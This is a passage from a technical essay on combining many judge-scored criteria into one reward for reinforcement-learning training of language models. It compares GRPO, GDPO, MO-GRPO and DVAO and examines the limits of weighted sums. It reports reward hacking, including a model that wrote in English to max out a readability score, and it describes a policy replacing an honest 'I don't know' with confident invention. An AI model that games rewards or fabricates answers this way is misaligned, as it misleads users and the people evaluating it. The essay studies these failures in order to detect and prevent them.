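GDPO also can't break some ties. Liu and colleagues give an example of three responses that score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other. Their own formula gives all three an advantage of zero, although they write that the advantages would be non-zero. The first reward normalises to 0.577, 0.577 and −1.155, and the second to the same numbers with the opposite signs, so the equally weighted sum is zero for every response. With two equally weighted criteria, this happens whenever all the responses in a group have the same total. GDPO would also tie the two example responses in the plain-language summary of *GDPO*, one accurate but verbose and the other brief but wrong, if they made up the whole group and the rewards were yes/no.

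### What GDPO achieved on tool calling

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling, where a model has to call external programs in a prescribed format. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on about 4,000 examples for 100 steps, with four responses per prompt. One reward, from 0 to 1, checked the format. The other, from −3 to 3, compared the tool calls with the correct ones. The figures below are for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a public benchmark. Figures for the trained models are averages over five runs.

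| Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

With the three-billion-parameter model, the gains over GRPO were smaller: accuracy rose from 39.20% to 40.87% and correct format from 81.64% to 82.23%.

These gains may come from correcting a difference in range between the rewards rather than from the finer distinctions between responses. The correctness reward had six times the range of the format reward, and normalising each reward separately removes that imbalance too. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects. A reward soup that scores every criterion from 1 to 5 has no such gap, so it might gain less from GDPO.

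The same imbalance probably caused the 0%. When all four responses have equally correct tool calls and differ only in format, the standard deviation of their scores is small, and dividing by it makes the update about as large as in groups that differ in correctness. Without the division, those format-only groups produce small updates, and groups that differ in correctness dominate the training. If this explanation is right, GRPO learned the format largely from groups in which correctness was tied. With fifteen criteria, few groups would tie on all but one.

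These experiments use at most three rewards. On a programming task with rewards for passing tests, staying short and running without errors, GDPO and GRPO passed about the same share of tests (67.8% and 68.1% on one benchmark), but fewer of GDPO's programs failed to run (18.8% against 20.3%).

GDPO is easy to try. The open-source library verl, which is made for this kind of training, lists it as a built-in option alongside GAE and GRPO. *GDPO* links to implementations for two other libraries, TRL and NeMo-RL, in its authors' own repository.

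### Equal weights, unequal influence

Although every weight in a reward soup is 1/K, the criteria rarely have the same effective influence on the advantage. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, derive an identity that shows why. If A_i is the normalised advantage that criterion i would give on its own, GRPO's advantage for the weighted sum is

A = Σ (w_i σ_i / σ_R) A_i

where σ_i is the standard deviation of criterion i within the group and σ_R is that of the combined reward. With equal weights, each criterion's multiplier is proportional to its spread. In the group of four, accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.32 and the other two criteria have 0.20, so accuracy counts about 1.6 times as much as each of the others.

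Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, measure influence by the correlation between a criterion's score and the advantage. For very large groups, they prove that

Corr(r_i, A) = (σ_i² + Σ Cov(r_i, r_j)) / (σ_i σ)

where the sum runs over all the other criteria and σ is the standard deviation of the total. A criterion therefore gains influence by varying a lot or by moving together with others. The result is the same without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because dividing by a constant doesn't change a correlation. For the same reason, it also holds for PPO on any one prompt, if the value model's prediction is a fixed baseline for the whole response.

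If two uncorrelated criteria have standard deviations of 0.30 and 0.05, their sum has a standard deviation of √(0.30² + 0.05²) = 0.304. The first criterion's correlation with the sum is 0.30/0.304 = 0.99, and the second's is 0.05/0.304 = 0.16. One point on either criterion adds the same amount to the reward, but in most comparisons between responses, the first criterion determines which one gets the higher reward.

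Unequal influence can also arise when every criterion has the same variance. Suppose that ten of the fifteen criteria correlate with one another at 0.8, as they might if the judge's general impression affects them all, and the other five are independent of everything. With each variance set to 1, the variance of the sum is

10 + 90 × 0.8 + 5 = 87

and its standard deviation is 9.33. Each of the ten has a correlation of (1 + 9 × 0.8)/9.33 = 0.88 with the sum, and each of the five has 1/9.33 = 0.11. The five independent criteria have a third of the nominal weight but account for only 6% of the variance of the reward. If candor is one of them, it has little effect on the updates.

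Normalising each criterion would correct the first case but not the second, where the variances are already equal. Grouping the overlapping criteria works better in the second case. If the average of the ten overlapping criteria counts as one criterion alongside the other five, each of the ten has a correlation of 0.34 with the total and each of the five has 0.41.

Small changes to the weights may not be enough either. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues halved the weight on an easy length reward, and the policy exceeded the length limit about as often as before.

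### What happened when the variances were evened out

Ichihara and colleagues' MO-GRPO appeared the year before GDPO and uses the same formula with equal weights, but without the batch step. If the K criteria are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, or 0.26 for fifteen criteria. Changing a criterion's units, for example by scoring it from 0 to 100, does not change the result.

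The first experiment was a simulated choice among 50 actions with three noisy rewards. All three rewards depended on the same underlying quality, but their noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. The second reward also fell slightly whenever the first rose. MO-GRPO found better actions faster than GRPO, which improved the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all. This is the clearest case for equalizing the variances, because the high-variance reward varied mostly from noise.

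In the next experiment, Ichihara and colleagues trained three small models to translate English into Japanese. One reward, BLEURT, scored the accuracy of a translation and another scored its readability. As a check that wasn't part of the reward, they had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, compare the results with translations from the untrained models. The table gives the scores for two of the models.

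| Model and training | Accuracy (BLEURT) | Readability | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina, untrained | 0.66 | 0.70 | – |
| Sarashina, GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina, MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Llama, untrained | 0.65 | 0.67 | – |
| Llama, GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama, MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

With GRPO, Llama learned to get high readability scores by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually by writing in English. One such output scored 0.99 for readability. During GRPO training with Sarashina, readability always varied more than accuracy did, which fits the theory.

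Something similar happened in Chinese. After GRPO, 68.7% of Llama's outputs weren't in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% after MO-GRPO. Ichihara and colleagues then added a large penalty for output in the wrong language. The share of outputs not in Chinese fell to 1.2% with GRPO and 0.6% with MO-GRPO, and the judge preferred the outputs to the untrained model's in 71.5% and 74.0% of cases, respectively. Once the penalty had corrected the reward, the normalisation made only a small difference.

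On a set of general instructions, one reward came from a reward model that tends to favor long answers, and the other measured how closely an answer matched the length of a reference answer. GRPO raised Llama's reward-model score from 5.26 to 5.56 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.37. MO-GRPO left both scores almost unchanged, at 5.28 and 0.42. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when two important rewards conflict. It is also a drawback, because giving opposing criteria equal influence can leave the policy with very little to learn from.

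Normalising within each group may not be necessary. When researchers estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, from an older set of translations, and kept them fixed, the results were only slightly worse than with MO-GRPO and there was no reward hacking. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalising group by group, but warn that fixed numbers can make training unstable when the data cover different domains. For a reward soup, fixed numbers have the advantage of keeping the trade-off between criteria the same from one group to the next.

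Ichihara and colleagues tested at most two rewards on any real task and used only automatic evaluations. They also acknowledge that equal influence is a poor aim when some criteria matter more than others or when some scores are less reliable.

### Does averaging weaken the signal?

Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, make a different objection to averaging, which is that it shrinks the variance of the reward. They group criteria into M classes, such as accuracy and completeness, and assume that each class's score has the same variance σ² and that no two classes have a correlation as high as ρ, where ρ is less than 1. With equal weights, the variance of the average is then less than

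σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

In the previous section, the same expression gave the variance of the judge's errors. Here it applies to the scores themselves, which also reflect real differences between responses.

The theorem's claim that the average varies less than any single criterion depends on the assumption of equal variances. Without it, the average can vary far more than a nearly constant criterion. For example, the average of two criteria with standard deviations of 0.30 and 0.05 has a variance of 0.023, which is lower than the first criterion's 0.09 but about nine times the second's 0.0025.

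The contraction occurs in practice. Lan and colleagues had an untrained Qwen3-4B write 16 responses to each of 5,000 medical prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark with expert-written criteria, and had Qwen3-32B score them. The figures are variances within each group of 16 responses, averaged over prompts.

| Reward | Variance |
|---|---|
| Weighted average of all criteria | 0.10 |
| Communication quality | 0.16 |
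| Accuracy | 0.17 |
| Completeness | 0.18 |
| Instruction following | 0.20 |
| Context awareness | 0.20 |

The variance of the average is 55% of the mean variance of the single classes. If the five classes were equally weighted, that would correspond to a typical correlation of about 0.44 between classes. The estimate is rough because the weights differ between prompts and many prompts have no criteria in some classes. For example, only 1,491 of the 5,000 prompts have any accuracy criteria.

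Lan and colleagues argue that the lower variance weakens the learning signal, and that this helps explain why training on one class at a time scored higher than training on the weighted average. But their main experiments used GRPO, whose group normalisation cancels any change that only rescales the rewards. It gives the advantages a variance of 1, whether the variance of the rewards was 0.10 or 0.20. If every difference between the rewards in a group halves, the standard deviation also halves and the advantages stay the same.

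The scale does matter in PPO and in versions of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation, though less than one might expect. Most training uses an optimiser such as AdamW, which adjusts each update to the recent size of the gradients, so shrinking all the advantages by the same factor changes little. But a KL penalty doesn't shrink with them. If the variance falls to 55%, the standard deviation falls to 74%, which has the same effect as raising the penalty's coefficient β by about a third.

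Rescaling cannot repair the more serious loss, which occurs when a response is better on one criterion and worse on another. The two differences partly cancel in the average, and what remains may be smaller than the judge's random errors. Group normalisation then enlarges the remainder and the errors together, so the policy gets an update of normal size in a partly random direction. The quality of the update depends on how large the real differences are relative to the noise, but the variance of the reward measures only the two combined.

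Averaging can even help in one respect, because the average's finer scale makes it less likely that every response in a group gets the same reward. When the rewards are all equal, the advantages are all zero and the group contributes nothing.

### High variance as signal or as noise

MO-GRPO and GDPO divide each criterion's scores by their spread so that criteria with a wide spread don't dominate. Jiang and colleagues interpret a wide spread as a sign that there is something to learn and a narrow one as noise. Their method, Dynamic Variance-adaptive Advantage Optimization (DVAO), normalises each criterion and then multiplies it by a weight proportional to w_i σ_i.

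The multiplication by σ_i undoes the division by σ_i. In one of their proofs, Jiang and colleagues rewrite the DVAO advantage as

A_j = (R_j − mean(R)) / Σ w_i σ_i

DVAO's numerator is the same as in GRPO on the plain weighted sum. Within a group, DVAO therefore gives the criteria the same relative weights as the plain sum, so high-variance criteria get more weight than they do under GDPO. In the group of four, the advantages are +0.51, +0.51, −0.17 and −0.86, so A and B are still tied.

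DVAO's denominator is the average of the criteria's standard deviations, while GRPO's is the standard deviation of the average score. The two denominators are equal when all the criteria rise and fall together. When criteria conflict, GRPO's is smaller, so its advantages are larger. The next table compares the methods on two pairs of responses with two equally weighted criteria. GDPO's figures are sums before the batch step.

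| Scores of the two responses | GRPO | DVAO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.00, 0.75) and (0.25, 0.25) | ±0.71 | ±0.71 | ±1.41 |
| (1.00, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75) | ±0.71 | ±0.14 | 0 |

In the first pair, one response is better on both criteria. In the second, each is better on one, and their averages differ by only 0.125. GRPO gives both pairs an update of the same size. DVAO makes the second update five times smaller, which seems sensible when the criteria conflict. In effect, it restores the contraction that GRPO's normalisation cancels, so prompts on which the criteria conflict have less influence on training. This benefit comes from how DVAO treats conflicting criteria, not from favoring high-variance ones.

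Jiang and colleagues compared the methods on math problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. These are the averages over five benchmarks for Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Training | Correct | Within the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.78% | 90.41% |
| GRPO on the plain average | 38.99% | 96.39% |
| Each reward normalised, then averaged | 38.75% | 96.23% |
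| GDPO | 13.41% | 97.81% |
| DVAO | 42.19% | 99.91% |

The method in the third row uses essentially the MO-GRPO formula, and it did no better than the plain average. GDPO differs from that method only in the batch step but did much worse, even worse than the untrained model. The same happened with a larger model, where GDPO got 14.69% correct and the plain average got 46.26%.

This is hard to reconcile with the results of Liu and colleagues, who also trained on math with a limit of 4,000 tokens. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they got 29.4% on the AIME competition problems using GDPO and 23.1% using GRPO. They also found that the batch step made training more stable. Part of the explanation may be that their models had already been trained to reason or follow instructions, while Jiang and colleagues started from base models. GDPO did better in Jiang and colleagues' tool-calling experiments,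 where it was slightly more accurate than the plain average with both of their models (52.73% against 51.02% with the smaller one). Their tables don't show how much results vary between training runs, and a single unlucky run could account for some of these gaps, though probably not for GDPO's collapse with two different models.

Dividing by the spread can magnify a judge's small mistakes, a problem that these experiments, with their rule-based rewards, could hardly reveal. Suppose four responses are equally ethical and each deserves a 5 for it, but the judge mistakenly gives one a 4. The mapped scores of 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.75 normalise to +0.5, +0.5, +0.5 and −1.5. In the group of four above, D's accuracy score of 0.25, the worst in the group, normalised to only −1.16. A one-point mistake on a criterion where the responses don't differ can therefore count for more than a serious factual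 error. In a plain average of fifteen criteria, the same mistake lowers the reward by 1/60.

When all but one of the responses in a group of G get the same score on a criterion, the remaining response's normalised score is (G − 1)/√G above or below zero, however small the difference. That is 1.5 with four responses and 3.75 with sixteen, so an isolated error has more weight in a larger group. A judge that gives almost everything a 4 or a 5 will produce many such cases.

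Weighting by spread has the opposite weakness, which is that it can favor a noisy reward. In the simulation by Ichihara and colleagues, the reward with the widest spread was mostly noise, and both GRPO and DVAO would give it the most weight. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favor a badly designed reward whose variance comes from noise. They tested it with only two rewards and leave larger numbers to future work.

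Whether to normalise a criterion's scores depends on why their spread is wide or narrow. If criteria use different units, as with the format and correctness rewards in tool calling, normalising clearly helps. If nearly every response already gets full marks for ethics, a narrow spread is appropriate, and dividing by it mostly amplifies errors. One pass of scoring isn't enough to tell these cases apart, because the scores mix real differences with noise. Having the judge score the same responses again gives some indication. If a criterion's scores vary about as much between the two passes as they do between responses, most of its spread is random error, and normalising would give that error the same influence as a real difference in accuracy.

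## What a weighted sum can and cannot express

A response that gets the lowest score on one of fifteen criteria and full marks on the rest has a reward of 0.933. If the criterion it fails is ethics, this unethical response gets a much higher reward than one that scores 4 on everything, which gets only 0.75. The ranking would be the same with a perfectly accurate judge, because it results from averaging the scores.

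### How far compensation goes

Compared with a response that scores 4 on every criterion, the unethical response loses three points on ethics and gains fourteen elsewhere. It could get the lowest score on two more criteria and still win, with an average of 0.80. Its average would fall below the other response's 0.75 only if it also got the lowest score on a fourth criterion.

Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that one of the main problems with current training methods is their use of a weighted sum, which lets enough gains on one quality offset any loss on another. They call such a sum "Archimedean".

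A judge's scores have a maximum, though, so high scores on other criteria can make up for only so much of a low one, and the weights determine how much. If ethics has weight w, the unethical response scores 1 − w, which is below 0.75 when w is above 0.25. A trainer can also make a single point of ethics outweigh all the other criteria combined by setting w above 0.8, because a point of ethics adds w/4 to the total and the other criteria together add at most 1 − w.

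A weighted sum can therefore give one criterion absolute priority, but only by leaving the other fourteen less than 0.2 of the weight between them. If they shared it equally, a point on any one of them would add less than 0.004 to the reward. A one-point mistake by the judge on ethics would outweigh all fourteen combined. Two criteria can't each have absolute priority over all fourteen others, because their weights would add up to more than one.

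### When adding scores is right

Suppose a judge scores two policies' responses as 0 or 1 for accuracy and for clarity. Half of the first policy's responses are both accurate and clear, and the other half are neither. Half of the second policy's responses are accurate but unclear, and the other half are clear but wrong. Both policies average 0.5 on each criterion, so they have the same weighted sum whatever the weights. Most people would probably prefer the first policy, because a clear explanation of a wrong answer is of little use and may mislead someone.

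Multi-attribute utility theory, a branch of decision analysis, has a name for the condition under which the two policies really are equally good. Under additive independence, a person's preferences depend only on how often each score occurs on each criterion, and it makes no difference which scores occur together. The value of a response then has the form

U = Σ w_i u_i(r_i)

where each u_i converts the score on one criterion into its value. These functions can be curves. A reward soup also assumes that they are straight lines, with equal steps.

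*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a related theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Under the theorem, if a group is indifferent between any two gambles that give every member the same expected utility, the group's own utility must be a linear combination of its members' utilities. If criteria replace members and scores replace utilities, the condition for a weighted sum is that only the average score on each criterion matters.

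Some pairs of criteria come close to meeting this condition, while others plainly don't.

| Relation | Example | Is a weighted sum of scores right? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate faults | Spelling and layout | Roughly, because a spelling mistake is about as annoying in a tidy answer as in an untidy one |
| Diminishing returns | Balanced perspectives | No, but converting the score with a curve before adding would fix it |
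| Threshold | A safe drug dose | No, because below the threshold the other qualities lose their value |
| One matters only if another is met | Step-by-step explanation and accuracy | No, because careful steps towards a wrong answer have little value |

The problem in the second row is the easiest to fix because it involves only one criterion. In the last two rows, the value of one score depends on another, so converting each score separately will not help.

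### Responses that no weights rank first

Equal weights were a mistake in the ethics example, but a weighted sum can also have a problem that better weights can't solve. A simpler example shows this, with three new responses scored on two criteria.

| Response | First criterion | Second criterion | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

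If the first criterion has weight w, A scores w, B scores 1 − w and C scores 0.45. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so C never comes first. Yet neither A nor B dominates C, and anyone who ranks responses by their worst score would choose C.

A graph with one criterion on each axis shows why. All points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. Maximising the sum means moving this line outward until it touches the last available point. That point is always A or B, because C lies behind the straight line from A to B, in a part of the front that bends inward. If C scored 0.55 on both criteria, it would lie beyond the line from A to B and have the highest weighted sum for any w between 0.45 and 0.55.

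In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) describe a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with both but less in total. The owner may prefer the third site because it partly satisfies clients who want different minerals. If that site's yield is low enough, no pair of prices makes it the most valuable, so no weighted sum of the two yields can express the owner's preference.

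The same thing can happen with fifteen criteria. Suppose the policy can write fifteen different responses, each with a 1 on a different criterion and 5s on the rest. The response that fails criterion i scores 1 − w_i. At least one criterion must have a weight of 1/15 or less, so at least one of these responses scores 0.933 or more, and no weights rank the response with 4s throughout first. Raising the weight on ethics lowers the unethical response's score, but it takes weight from other criteria and reduces the penalty for failing one of those.

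*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls weighted sums "by far the most popular" way of combining several objectives in sequential decision problems. Bao and colleagues cite work from 2008 by Vamplew and others for the claim that a weighted sum can't recover policies in the inward-bending parts of the Pareto front. This claim is about policies, whereas A, B and C are single responses.

### What changes when the policy can randomise

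A language model can write different responses to the same prompt. If it writes A with probability p and B otherwise, its expected scores are (p, 1 − p). At p = 0.5, they are (0.5, 0.5), which beats C on both criteria, so a policy that always writes C is not on the Pareto front.

This works for any set of responses. A policy's expected score vector is

V(π) = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y)

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. Choosing between two policies at random gives the corresponding average of their score vectors. The set of attainable vectors is therefore convex, which means that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. A convex set has no inward-bending parts for a weighted sum to miss.

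The result is less obvious when a policy takes many steps and must choose each action from the current state alone. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the set is convex in this case too, although researchers had believed for more than a decade that it was irregular. Every point on the Pareto front is therefore optimal for some choice of weights. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, add that the set is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. They also confirm that the guarantee fails for policies that can't randomise.

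A policy may not even need randomness. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example in which a policy chooses repeatedly between actions worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Alternating between the first two averages about (1.5, 1.5) per step over a long run, which is better than always taking the third. A language model answers many prompts, so it could get a similar average by writing responses like A to half of them and like B to the rest.

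These proofs allow any assignment of probabilities to actions, but a network of limited size may not be able to represent every such assignment. This is a minor obstacle, because a company could train two models and pick one at random for each request.

Choosing a point on the front is harder than reaching one, however. When both criteria have weight 0.5, A and B each score 0.5, and so does every mixture of the two. At weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the best policy writes only A. Lu and colleagues point out that almost every set of weights leads to a corner of the front. The points in between need exactly the right weights, and even then training may return any of the tied policies. Equal weights therefore don't guarantee a balanced result, since a policy that always writes A gets the same reward as an even mixture of A and B.

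Qiu and colleagues prefer Tchebycheff scalarisation for this reason. It takes the shortfall from the best attainable score on each criterion, multiplies it by that criterion's weight, and minimises the largest result. If a policy writes A with probability p and B otherwise, and the first criterion has weight w, the two weighted shortfalls are w(1 − p) and (1 − w)p. The larger of them is smallest when p = w. A weight of 0.7 on the first criterion gives a policy that writes A 70% of the time, whereas the weighted sum gives a policy that always writes A. But Tchebycheff scalarisation of average scores still accepts a mixture in which every response fails one criterion.

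### The average response and the single response

The even mixture of A and B has better average scores than C but never produces a response with both qualities. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether people care about the average over many responses or about each response.

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) distinguishes two objectives that differ only in when they apply f, the function that turns a score vector into its utility. The first, called scalarised expected returns, averages the scores over many responses and then applies f, giving f(E[r]). The second, called expected scalarised returns, applies f to each response's scores and then averages the results, giving E[f(r)]. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) credits the distinction to Roijers and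 colleagues. In the table below, f returns the worst score.

| Policy | Expected scores | Worst of the average scores | Average of the worst scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| A or B with equal probability | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Always C | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The mixture does better than C under the first objective but worse under the second. If f were a weighted sum, the order of the operations would not matter, and the mixture would do better under both.

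*An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* illustrates the second objective with a patient whose treatment involves a trade-off between a cure and side effects. The patient cares about their own outcome and does not benefit from a good average over other patients. Roijers and colleagues likewise say that tossing a coin to choose a patient's treatment may be inappropriate.

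Most uses of a language model require each answer to have several qualities at once. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together needs an answer that is both accurate and candid about any doubt. If the answer is accurate but hides the doubt, a candid but inaccurate answer to someone else doesn't make up for it.

The average is the right measure for some other qualities. A company that pays for computing by the token cares about the total length of its model's responses, so a long answer to one user and a short one to another can offset each other. Someone who uses a model hundreds of times may care more about its usual tone than about any one reply.

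Separate averages for each criterion can't reveal this kind of problem. The mixture of A and B averages 0.5 on both criteria, and so does a policy that writes a perfect response half the time and a useless one otherwise. The two differ in the share of responses that fail at least one criterion, which is 100% for the mixture and 50% for the other policy.

### What a single reward can rank

The distinction also limits what a famous negative result implies. Skalse and Abate asked when a single reward function can rank all policies in the same order as some rule that combines their average scores. They proved that it can do so only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes four natural rules:

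- rank policies by their worst average score;
- rank them by the most important criterion and use the next one only to break ties;
- count how many criteria reach a required level;
- bring one criterion up to a required level and then maximise another.

No single reward can express the first rule. The rule scores a policy that always writes A at 0, a policy that always writes B at 0, and an even mixture of the two at 0.5. Under any single reward, the mixture's expected reward is halfway between those of the two policies, so if theirs are equal, the mixture's must be the same.

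Skalse and Abate's standard is demanding because the reward has to rank every pair of policies correctly, including poor ones. They argue that training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to guide choices among imperfect ones. They note that if the reward only had to make one chosen policy optimal, a suitable reward would exist for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state.

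*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the best attainable value of the worst average score equals the optimal value of a weighted sum with suitably chosen weights. In the example, the highest weighted score is max(w, 1 − w, 0.45). Its minimum, at w = 0.5, is 0.5, which is also the worst average score of the even mixture. But the policy that always writes A is also optimal at those weights, so maximizing the weighted sum gives the right value but may not give the right policy.

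The negative result applies to rules that depend on average scores. Training can still use a nonlinear rule on each response. The worst of a response's fifteen scores is a single number, so PPO or GRPO can use it as a reward just as they use the average. Its expected value also depends on which scores occur together, so the theorem doesn't cover rules based on it.

Conversations with several turns are harder, because a nonlinear rule for the whole conversation doesn't split into separate rewards for each turn. Roijers and colleagues give an example in which the conversation's score is the smaller of two totals. Suppose the next reply can add either (4, 4) or (0, 5). If the totals so far are (3, 3), adding (4, 4) is better, since it gives (7, 7) instead of (3, 8). If they are (5, 0), adding (0, 5) is better, since it gives (5, 5) instead of (9, 4). The better reply depends on the scores of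 earlier turns, so a reward based on each turn alone can't express the rule. A judge that scores the whole conversation once at the end avoids this problem.

### What the KL penalty changes

So far the only aim has been a high reward, but training also includes the KL penalty. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that the exponential formula from the first section still gives the ideal policy, with the weighted score as the reward.

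Suppose the starting policy writes A, B and C equally often and the two criteria have equal weights. A and B then have a reward of 0.50, and C has a reward of 0.45. With β at 0.1, dividing each reward by β and taking the exponential gives e⁵ = 148.4 for A and B and e^4.5 = 90.0 for C. Dividing these values by the total for A, B and C, 386.8, gives probabilities of 0.38, 0.38 and 0.23.

| β | A | B | C |
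|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.28 |

With the penalty, each set of weights has exactly one best policy, whereas without it every mixture of A and B was equally good. Small changes in the weights also have small effects. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49 and β at 0.1, the probabilities are 0.42, 0.35 and 0.23, whereas without the penalty the policy would write only A. Lu and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for a bonus on the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness. With the bonus, each set of weights selects a single point, which moves smoothly as the weights change. When the starting policy is uniform, the KL penalty has the same effect as an entropy bonus.

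With the penalty, training still shifts probability from C to A and B, but more slowly. Training with β at 0.1 raises the share of responses with a zero on one criterion from two thirds to 77%, even though the average reward rises slightly, from 0.483 to 0.488. If the reward were each response's worst score, training with the same penalty would give C a probability of 0.98.

How much harm this does depends on the starting policy. If the policy starts out writing C 90% of the time and A and B 5% each, training with β at 0.1 reduces C only to 85%, while training with β at 0.05 reduces it to 77%. A strong penalty can thus keep a balanced policy fairly balanced, but it does so by preserving the model's earlier behavior, whether good or bad.

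How people use the trained model also matters. Many systems make the model write its most likely text, or something close to it, to get more consistent answers. A system that always picked the likeliest of the three responses would never choose C, which has a probability of 0.23, compared with 0.38 for each of the other two.

### A separate objection about gradients

Some researchers object to weighted sums because the criteria's gradients can conflict, whatever the shape of the Pareto front. A criterion's gradient is the direction in which changing the model's parameters improves that criterion fastest. When gradients conflict, following their weighted average may improve one criterion and worsen another, even if a different direction would improve both.

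Suppose a model has two parameters and the gradients for two criteria are (1, 0) and (−2, 1). Their average is (−0.5, 0.5). A small step in that direction lowers the first criterion at a rate of 0.5 and raises the second at a rate of 1.5. A step in the direction (1, 3) would raise both at a rate of 1.

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for such cases. It trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with a separate loss for each objective. At each step, it adds a correction to the weighted gradient that favors objectives the weighted gradient serves badly. Each objective's weight in the correction is capped at its assigned weight.

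The method changes how training proceeds more than where it ends up. Chen and colleagues prove that when their algorithm converges, it reaches a critical point of the weighted loss, where the gradient is zero. Ordinary training on the weighted loss targets the same kind of point. A neural network can have many such points, some better than others, so the method may still matter in practice. But the proof gives no reason to expect the method to find a balanced response that the weighted sum ranks below a lopsided one.

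### The objection that survives

Bao and colleagues make the geometric claim that a weighted sum misses part of the Pareto front. This is true of single responses and of policies that can't randomise. It is false for the expected scores of policies that can, and their argument omits such policies. Language models can randomise, so the claim is wrong as a general statement about training them.

The claim about compensation holds whatever the shape of the front. A reward soup ranks a response with one terrible score above a response that is good throughout if the first response's other scores are high enough. Putting more weight on a criterion can correct the ranking when it is the only one known to be at risk, but no set of weights can do so when any of the fifteen might fail. Randomising doesn't help the person who receives the failing response.

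Bao and colleagues' evidence is weaker than the mathematics. They tested four models on 91 prompts that involved conflicting goals, disagreement between the people affected, or missing information. Only 13.7% of the 364 responses handled the difficulty properly, or 27.2% counting partial successes. This suggests that the models were bad at such cases, but the test didn't compare models trained on weighted sums with models trained in other ways. They also cite a finding that about 40% of the code from GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, had exploitable security flaws, but this doesn't show that a weighted reward caused the flaws.

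How often compensation does harm depends on which responses the policy can write. In the example, C loses because A and B are each perfect on one criterion and the best balanced response is mediocre. If the policy could write a response that scored 0.95 on both criteria, both the equal-weight average and the worst-score rule would rank it first. Many qualities improve together. The danger is greatest when a policy can gain on several criteria by scoring lower on one, for example by replacing an honest "I don't know" with a confident, detailed invention. If the judge doesn't recognise the invention as false, the response may gain on helpfulness, question answering and multi-aspect analysis, and lose only on candor.

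## Signs of conflict and reward hacking during training

Training aims to raise the average reward, so the average nearly always rises. This shows that the algorithm works, but not that the responses are getting better. If fourteen criteria each rise by 0.09 and candor falls by 0.36, the average still rises by 0.06, the same as if all fifteen had risen by 0.06. Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its reward without doing what the reward's designers wanted. Other numbers can reveal it, and most of them are already in the judge's output.

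### One criterion falls while the average rises

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) uses the term cross-objective interference for training that improves some objectives while others get worse. It derives a rule that predicts how the next small update will change each objective.

An ideal update with a small step size η multiplies each response's probability by exp(ηR), where R is the combined reward, and then rescales. When η is small, exp(ηR) is close to 1 + ηR, and the expected score on criterion m changes by about

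η · Cov(r_m, R)

The covariance is positive if responses with higher rewards also tend to do better on criterion m, and negative if they tend to do worse. For an equal-weight average, it equals the criterion's variance plus its covariances with the other criteria, all divided by K. This same quantity determines the criterion's effective influence. A criterion therefore falls when its negative covariances with the others outweigh its own variance.

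If the policy writes the four responses A to D from the section on the policy update equally often, the covariance with the average is 0.036 for accuracy, 0.021 for helpfulness and exactly zero for candor. A and B have the same reward, and their candor scores lie equally far above and below the mean, so they cancel. The next update therefore improves accuracy and helpfulness and leaves candor unchanged. If the policy wrote B twice as often as each of the others, the covariance for candor would be −0.005 and the update would lower candor. The sign of the covariance depends on what the policy currently writes, so a criterion can improve early in a run and fall later.

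Lu and Jiang also work through a prompt with only two likely responses. If p is the probability of the response that is worse on criterion m, the covariance is

p(1 − p) · (r_good − r_bad) · (R_good − R_bad)

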